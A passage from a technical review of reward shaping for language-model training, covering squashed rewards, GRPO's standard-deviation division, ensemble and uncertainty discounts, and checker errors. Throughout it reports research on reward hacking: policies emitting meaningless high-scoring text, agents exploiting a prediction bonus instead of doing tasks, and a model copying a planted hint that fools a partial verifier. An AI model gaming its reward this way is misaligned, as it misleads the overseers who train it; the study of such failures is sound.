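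PAR flattens roughly where the reward model becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the predicted chance of beating the reference with win rates from a stronger judge. The two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8, but higher predictions were poorly calibrated. At a prediction of 0.95, PAR's slope is about a fifth of its slope at 0.5.

The extreme case of squashing is a threshold that gives the same score to every answer above it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives such a threshold as the optimal reward in its model. But a small change near the threshold can flip an answer's reward, and many answers tie, so the paper also offers a sigmoid with adjustable steepness as a more robust version.

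### Squashing or just shrinking

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and several versions of the same reward. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% |
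| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Raw score, standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Centered log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores ruined the policy. When asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way produced a string of impressive words with no meaning. Clipping didn't help, probably because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the cap too.

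The second-best reward in the table rescales scores by their minimum and maximum. This is a straight-line transformation with no squashing, so it mainly makes the scores smaller, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. In separate runs, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal training, not at equal KL divergence, so much of PAR's advantage over raw scores may come from weaker optimization. This may also be why the log-sigmoid did so much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The shape of PAR's curve may matter more in long runs, since the rescaled reward's win rate fell during a second pass through the data while PAR's stayed high.

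Another part of the benefit is specific to PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. GRPO has no critic, and PAR helped less there. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% as the score kept rising, while PAR ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during a run. Its main advantage is keeping performance high for longer, so it matters less when training stops.

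GRPO can also undo the squashing. Suppose four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. PAR turns these into rewards between 0.982 and 0.999, a range so narrow that it would barely move the policy. GRPO then divides by the rewards' small standard deviation, which makes the updates full-sized again.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

For each answer in a group, GRPO calculates an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability:

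advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have a mean of 0.7015 and a standard deviation of 0.001118, and the advantages are exactly the same. If gaps of 0.001 are just noise in the reward model, GRPO treats that noise as a strong preference. With only two answers per group, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the sign of the difference survives, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. (If all the scores are identical, as when every answer fails a pass-or-fail check, the advantages are zero.)

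*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation, not subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes. Within one group, the division changes only the size of the update, not its direction. The problem is that it also changes how much weight each group gets relative to the others.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers' true qualities have a standard deviation of 1 on prompt A but only 0.01 on prompt B. Noise then accounts for 1% of the variance in scores on A and 99% on B. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores makes both prompts count equally. Without that division, advantages on A are typically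 ten times as large as those on B.

The harm depends on the kind of error. Independent noise pushes the policy in different directions on different prompts, so it partly averages out, though it makes training less efficient. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for a given amount of noise, the error in GRPO's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. A consistent bias, such as a slight preference for dark images, pushes the policy in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out.

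### Near-ties in images and chat

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "illusory advantage" for a large advantage that comes from a tiny score gap. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160, even as the scores kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores and failed sooner, which is consistent with illusory advantages causing the failures, but the two reward models differ in many other ways.

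To fix this, they had a judge compare every pair of images in a group and used each image's win rate as its reward. On their benchmark of how well images match prompts, the model trained this way scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the model trained on UnifiedReward's scores. But the judge was a different reward model, so they also ran a control that turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The control greatly reduced the drift toward dark images but raised the benchmark score only to 64.3.

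They conclude that comparing images instead of maximizing scores stabilizes training. However, the control still amplifies near-ties. Four images scoring 0.700 to 0.703 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO again turns into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates do limit outliers, which may be why the control worked. In a group of eight, one unusual score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, while the highest possible with untied win rates is 1.53.

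A more direct test is to remove the division and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a learned reward model and 10,000 prompts from real chats. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the answers became slightly more varied. In two more comparisons, where the reward included a bonus for diversity, removing the division raised the win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points. On a second benchmark, creative writing improved in two of the three comparisons and got slightly worse in the other.

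These are single training runs, but the consistent gains in win rate suggest that dividing by the standard deviation does harm when a learned reward is noisy. The design doesn't show exactly why, because removing the division has two effects. It stops near-ties from counting as much as clear differences, and it changes the overall size of the updates relative to the KL penalty. Dividing every group by the same constant would isolate the first effect.

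### Overconfident forecasts from an honest reward

The division can also do damage when the reward model makes no errors. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper score, so reporting the true probability maximizes the expected reward.

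In the first experiment, a minimal model learned the rates of 20 categories of event, choosing among forecasts from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B used data from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

| | Expected calibration error | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated events, with division | 0.239 | 75% |
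| Simulated events, without division | 0.002 | 75% |
| Gene experiments, with division | 0.292 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, without division | 0.036 | 68% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%, and 1% for the rest. Its forecasts still fell on the right side of 50%, but they no longer distinguished a 55% event from a 95% one.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 99%. The average reward is −0.61 for the 70% forecast and −1.39 for the 99% forecast, which gets a large penalty when the event doesn't happen. But both forecasts in a group are scored on the same outcome, and GRPO divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If the event happens, the 99% forecast gets the higher reward and an advantage of +1. If it doesn't happen, the 99% forecast gets an advantage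 of −1, however large the penalty was. Since the event happens 70% of the time, the 99% forecast has an average advantage of +0.4, so GRPO reinforces it despite its lower average reward.

A transformation can preserve the order of rewards within every group and still reverse the order of the average rewards. Bereket and Leskovec's analysis shows the same bias in large groups. As forecasts concentrate above 50%, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it.

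*AlphaBet* (2026) confirms the result in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained as a forecasting agent. Whether the reward was the Brier or the logarithmic score, the division made both scores progressively worse but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. Most of the loss was in the calibration part of the score rather than the refinement part.

### A small bonus takes over

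Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. Over a whole attempt, this bonus could add or subtract at most 0.1, so it looked too small to matter next to the 10 points for success.

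But early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail. The bonus is then almost the only thing that varies. If s is an attempt's total change in accuracy and λ the weight on the bonus, the advantage is approximately

λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were all between 7 and 9, and success fell to 1% or less. (Values this large are possible because the software pooled the individual steps of all the attempts in a group.) The agents had learned to stay in familiar situations where they could predict everything, and they used up all 50 steps without completing the task.

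| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus, with division | 49.5% |
| Bonus, with division | 1.0% |
| Bonus, with division, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, without division | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without division | 52.6% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the division step, so they are the clearest evidence that the division itself can cause a collapse. Most conditions had a single run, but the 50-point difference is far larger than the measurement error of a few points. The last two rows also show that the bonus did not help even when it was harmless.

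Wang also replaced the bonus with random values that had the same variance but that the agent couldn't influence. Success dropped to 23.4%, so amplified noise slowed learning a great deal, but the agent stopped doing the task altogether only when it could exploit the amplified term. The division doesn't make every small term harmful. All the agents received a small penalty for invalid actions, which the division could amplify in the same way, and those without the bonus trained normally.

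### When the division helps

If small gaps are reliable, amplifying them is useful. A policy would normally learn very slowly from the compressed version of S, with scores from 0.50 to 0.53. After the division, these scores work as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) argue more generally that the division adapts the step size to the local curvature of the training objective, and prove that under mild conditions it makes training converge faster than the basic policy-gradient method. They tested the theory on mathematics problems, but at 7 billion parameters they found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes.

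Pass-or-fail scores limit both the benefit and the risk of dividing by the standard deviation, because they can't produce near-ties. With eight answers per group, the standard deviation is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. Li and colleagues likewise found that the division had little effect on mathematics problems with exact checks.

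Fractional scores carry more risk. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of respondents who named the item. If only one recommendation in a group scores above zero, it gets the same advantage whether one of 40 respondents named it or all 40 did. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. The researchers describe this as a worst case. A 2-billion-parameter model trained normally with the same reward and a control on length, and dividing by each group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by one computed across the whole batch.

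## Experiments with rewards that discount uncertain scores

Squashing flattens every score well above the reference answer, including scores that the reward model gets right. A more selective remedy lowers a score only where the reward model is unsure and leaves the gaps between well-understood answers as sharp as before. Researchers call this pessimism, and it usually takes the form of a lower bound:

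discounted score = score − k × uncertainty

If all the answers to a prompt are equally uncertain, the rule subtracts the same amount from each score and their order stays the same. If some are more uncertain than others, the rule can reorder them and change which answer best-of-n selects, which squashing can't do.

The constant k sets how cautious the rule is, and the rule can be too cautious. The table shows the two unequally noisy estimates from the shrinkage example and a third, more precise one.

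| Estimate | Standard deviation of noise | Expected true value | Discounted, k = 1 | Discounted, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 1.27 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Without a discount, the rule picks the noisiest answer. With k = 1, it picks the answer that is best on average. With k = 3, it picks the safe, mediocre answer, a worse result than with no discount. In practice, someone also has to estimate the noise levels.

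### Disagreement within an ensemble

Disagreement between reward models is one sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score (the "worst case"), or the average minus a constant k times the variance.

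Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at 7, while all five score another answer at 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. The second scores higher under the worst-case rule, 2.5 to 2, and under the variance rule with k = 0.5, 2.5 to 1.

The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in the main tests, reward models of 44 million. Using best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the ensembles ended with about 30% more true reward than single reward models did on average. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, the advantage was about 75%. With these noisy labels, true reward declined at large n under the plain average, but not under the worst-case or variance rule.

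In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced true reward. Ensembles that need less compute may work as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring heads on one shared network achieved true reward similar to that of three separate reward models.

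An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and that both kinds beat single reward models. But some reward hacking remained in every ensemble because the members had similar error patterns.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for the plain average of m reward models from independent runs of the same training procedure. As m grows, the true reward of the KL-regularized optimum for this average approaches that of the optimum for the procedure's expected score, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If the expected score equals the true reward, the ensemble approaches the best possible policy.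 If the procedure is biased, adding models only leads more reliably to the biased policy.

The guarantee is weakest under strong optimization. It includes a constant that, for scores between −1 and 1, could be as large as exp(2/β)/β, which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. This is a worst case, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't run experiments on ensembles. The theorem also doesn't cover discounts for disagreement, the method that stopped the decline in Coste and colleagues' noisy tests.

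### Distance from familiar answers

Another approach is to discount answers that are unlike the usual ones, whether or not reward models disagree about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network on typical answers from the policy to predict a reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well only on familiar kinds of answers, so its squared prediction error can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

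They tested best-of-n with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
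|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus uncertainty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the discount removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The discount helped there by outweighing the reward model's misleading high scores rather than by identifying which scores to trust.

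Familiar answers also tend to have the right format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. The discount moved it down to 996th, probably because of the missing line. In another example, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from enforcing the format, which a much simpler check could do.

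The results also depend on how uncertainty is estimated. When the small network learned to predict the features of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 was at best 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own features. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features more accurately but gave worse results than smaller ones, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. These tests used the discounted score only to select among the policy's own samples. A policy trained on that score might learn to produce bad answers with high reward scores and low estimated uncertainty.

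### A predicted variance

A reward model can also report its own uncertainty. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling both for every answer leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless for best-of-n, since it also doubles r − k·s and keeps the order. A more practical difficulty is that a 60–40 split among annotators could mean a small gap or a large variance, and one comparison per answer can't show which. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on comparisons learned means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated.

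Their solution is to add two labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has a 93.3% chance of exceeding the first and a 30.9% chance of exceeding the second. Its mean is then 1.5 standard deviations above −1 and 0.5 standard deviations below 1. The thresholds are 2 apart, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 0.5.

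On one dataset, the extra labels raised ranking accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. The labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, and the baseline models didn't get them, so part of the gain may come from knowledge passed on by stronger models. The best evidence for discounting comes from best-of-n, where a gold model rated the selected answers higher when the score was a lower quantile (a larger k). In PPO training, the model with the extra labels remained effective, while the one that learned its variances from comparisons alone soon led to reward hacking.

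This variance mainly describes how much people disagree about an answer. It doesn't automatically rise for answers unlike any in the training data, and a reward model may wrongly predict a low variance for them.

### Discounting the size of an update

A method for policy-gradient training from April 2026, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates how easily a small change in the reward model would turn an increase in an answer's probability into a decrease, or the reverse. It considers changes to the model's final layer, which turns an answer's features into a score. The smallest change that could reverse the direction is the size of the answer's advantage divided by the distance between its features and the group's average features. The method then moves each advantage toward zero by

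ε × distance

With ε = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 if the distance is 1. If the distance is 4, the advantage becomes −0.2, and training lowers the answer's probability. Negative advantages move up in the same way, so the method reduces penalties as well as rewards.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model rated the trained policy's answer above a human-written one. Ordinary training here means GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the ensemble uses the variance rule from Coste and colleagues.

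| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

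The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests, a much less favorable result than in 2023. Its three reward models were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, although larger ones didn't help with Pythia-1B. The new method had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%.

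Some of these figures come from a single run. The researchers chose every method's settings by win rate under the gold model, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown. At a very small KL penalty of 0.001, the true reward collapsed even with the new method, so discounting didn't remove the need to limit optimization.

### Tuning how far to trust the score

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) choose one setting for how strongly to optimize instead of estimating each answer's uncertainty. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards. For best-of-n, it finds the n at which drawing more samples stops helping. For soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high scores, it tunes the temperature.

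One controlled test used 60,000 generated answers to a single prompt. The true reward equaled the score except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. Another experiment used small reward models trained on a gold model's labels. When best-of-n made the true reward rise and then fall, the tuned methods reached the peak without the later decline. When the reward model consistently favored worse answers, the best setting was to ignore its scores.

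HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of the answers have a true reward of 0.5, the next 40% have 1, the next 9.9% have 0, and the top 0.1% have 1. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.65 at n = 1, 0.69 at n = 2, 0.06 at n = 64 and over 0.99 at n = 5,000, so a search for a turning point could settle on n = 2.

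The main practical drawback is that tuning requires a sample of true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it once from a stronger but more expensive judge, in which case the tuning is only as good as that judge.

### Is best-of-n a poor choice?

Because best-of-n can do badly in the worst case even with an ideal n, Huang and colleagues proposed the pessimistic rule mentioned earlier. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratio of an answer's new probability p to its starting probability p₀, not on the logarithm of that ratio. Maximizing Σ p·r − (β/2) Σ p²/p₀ gives

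p/p₀ = (score − cutoff)/β, or 0 for scores below the cutoff

The multiplier grows linearly, not exponentially. If the scores are bounded, any answer's probability can rise only by a limited amount, however many samples one draws. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, although Block is an author of both papers. Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true reward and the reward model's error by average squared error. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against the starting policy's answers, and error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers is better. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared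 method can be arbitrarily worse than a variant they propose.

In the four-answer example, best-of-n picks the same answers using S or the compressed version of S. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared formula reaches an expected quality of 0.775 with S but 0.525 with the compressed version. Neither signal has any ranking errors, so a low rate of ranking errors can't guarantee good results for a method that uses the gaps between scores.

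Win rate, however, ignores how bad the losses are. Suppose the starting policy's answers are all worth 50 out of 100, and a selector returns an answer worth 51 in 90% of cases and one worth 0 in the rest. The selector wins 90% of comparisons but lowers average quality to 45.9. Sriraman and Block prove that making few ranking errors doesn't guarantee a high expected true reward, so the two sets of results are compatible. They argue that the numerical true reward means little when people supply only comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions might beat one that gives them directly but still be unacceptable.

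If answers are either right or wrong, the two definitions of success agree, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under both. For graded answers, the choice depends on whether occasional terrible answers matter more than frequent small improvements. Sriraman and Block add that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-squared method in Huang and colleagues' experiments, though Huang and colleagues report several cases where their method peaked higher. Both groups agree that best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking when n is too large.

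Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n came close to the highest average score any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. The researchers measured the same score that the methods were optimizing, so best-of-n raises a score very efficiently, but this is an advantage only if the score is accurate.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

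A discount based on disagreement can't correct a preference that reward models share, such as one for answers that express confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added confidence scores on a scale of 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench, choosing them at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low.

ArmoRM, the reward model that Razin and colleagues used as their true reward, normally scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. When two copies of the same answer differed only in stated confidence, it scored the more confident copy higher 97% of the time for good answers and 87% of the time for bad ones. When the bad answer stated high confidence and the good one low confidence, it scored the good one higher only 41% of the time. Training on such a reward can teach a policy to sound confident whether or not it is right. This cause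 of overconfidence is different from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One of them, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to score good answers higher when they state high confidence and bad answers higher when they state low confidence. Before fine-tuning, one reward model scored the confident version of a bad answer above the unconfident version 94% of the time. Afterward, it did so 38% of the time. Its ranking accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 83% to 82%.

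PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the answer, and adds

2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer one point above the running average gains 0.8 for stating a confidence of 0.9, and an answer one point below it loses 0.8. A weakness is that the running average covers all prompts, so a good answer to a prompt with generally low scores could lose reward for being confident.

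The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

| Test and training | ECE | AUC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PPO | 0.257 | 0.523 | 73.9% |
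| GSM8K, PPO-M | 0.191 | 0.550 | 77.0% |
| GSM8K, PPO-C | 0.155 | 0.558 | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO | 0.177 | 0.629 | 73.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-M | 0.156 | 0.579 | 73.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-C | 0.117 | 0.605 | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO | 0.473 | 0.585 | 41.1% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-M | 0.428 | 0.567 | 43.7% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-C | 0.329 | 0.519 | 46.8% |

Calibration error fell in every row, and the share of correct answers mostly held steady or rose. Answer quality in open-ended conversation changed little. On the benchmark MT-Bench, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 out of 10 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7.

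Leng and colleagues report that AUC improved as well, but it fell on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA with both corrections. Calibration improved on those datasets, in that the models' average confidence came closer to their average success rate, but their confidence on individual answers became a poorer guide to which ones were right. Even on GSM8K, where AUC rose, stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

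## Experiments with pass-or-fail checks and grading rubrics

Math problems and programming tasks often don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution, or run the code against tests, and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A good check separates right answers from wrong ones as sharply as possible, but it doesn't rank the answers within either group.

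### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group passes or every answer fails. When each of eight answers has an independent chance p of passing, the chance of such a uniform group is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.95, so a policy learns less from the same prompts as it improves.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect while training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. The share of answers that produced no update rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. The loss of signal could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but it can't by itself explain the decline, because answers that produce no update don't change the policy.

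Groups in which every answer fails are more worrying than groups in which every answer passes. When every answer passes, the policy has little left to learn about correctness on that problem, and the main drawback is wasted computation. When every answer fails, the policy still has to learn the problem, but the check doesn't show which attempt came closest. Partial credit would show this, but Shang and colleagues found that it can also trap training on a half-right answer.

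### Checks that accept wrong answers

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and a random fifth of the wrong ones. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones average 0.2, so training still favors correct answers, though with a weaker signal. If the check instead always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind scores as well as a correct answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic errors like this in controlled experiments and found that training slowed, stalled or collapsed, depending on the type of error. A check's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

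Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task that shows the collapse. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table in the prompt. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the check covered only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers ran 20 rounds of GRPO. In a second set of runs, they also audited some accepted answers and used the true labels to push the policy away from accepted errors.

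| Share of answers to test prompts | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The set-up is highly artificial. The researchers planted the hint, and before GRPO they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included copying it. As a result, the model already produced accepted errors more often than correct answers when GRPO began. They also used no KL penalty. The experiment provides little evidence about how often real checks fail this badly, but it shows what can happen once a policy often produces errors that pass.

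The check gave accepted errors and correct answers the same score, so at the KL-regularized optimum they would have kept their relative proportions on each prompt. If those proportions were the same on every prompt, even the strongest optimization would have ended with about 44% correct answers (30.5/69.5). Policy-gradient training can instead widen a small initial lead for the errors. In the simple policy with one logit per answer, an accepted answer's logit grows in proportion to its probability, so the more common of two equally scored answers increases its lead.

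A language model's answers also share features, so training on correct answers can make errors more likely. Moya and colleagues combine this effect with the snowballing to derive a condition for when errors become more common. They illustrate it with a simulated policy with shared features. When errors made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

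They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the check's verdicts and the policy's probabilities and gradients alone, because the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Some outside information about correctness is necessary. In this task, it was enough to audit a quarter of the accepted answers, which took an average of 72 labels per run. However, the audits were always right, and the errors were all of one easily recognizable kind.

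### An exact check with badly weighted parts

A model can also learn bad habits from a reward in which every measurement is exact. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of a security system. The system applies fixed rules to decide whether to allow an AI agent's request, such as a request to send a file to an outside address. Each request has ten features, and the model must name a set of them that guarantees the decision and includes none that are unnecessary. It can't see the rules, but it can test a limited number of altered requests and candidate explanations. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every right answer exactly.

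The first reward added these parts, minus 0.01 for each altered request that the model tested:

- 0.25 × the share of the necessary features that the model named (recall)
- 0.15 × the share of the named features that were necessary (precision)
- 0.25 if the named features guaranteed the decision
- 0.20 if the set was exactly minimal
- 0.15 for finishing properly

Within 25 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.012, while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%. The average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

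When there is only one minimal set, naming it still earns the highest possible reward. The problem arises under uncertainty. Suppose a model has established that two features matter and that a third might. Naming the third needlessly lowers the reward by 0.25 (0.05 for precision and 0.20 for exactness). Wrongly omitting it lowers the reward by 0.53 (0.08 for recall, 0.25 for the missing guarantee and 0.20 for exactness). Naming it therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that it matters is above about 32%.

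A revised reward gave 0.50 for exactness and subtracted 0.05 for each extra feature, which raises that threshold to about 49%. In the main run, the share of exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 requests used to monitor training. But on 64 held-out requests it rose only from 53% to 56%, which is consistent with no change. In a second run with the same reward, the share collapsed to 6%. Training that started from the researchers' best model, already exact 92% of the time, never made an update, because in all 21 steps the sampled answers to each request received equal rewards. The revised weights made padding less attractive, but these short runs give no good evidence that the exact reward improved the model's answers.

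### Rubrics that separate great answers from good ones

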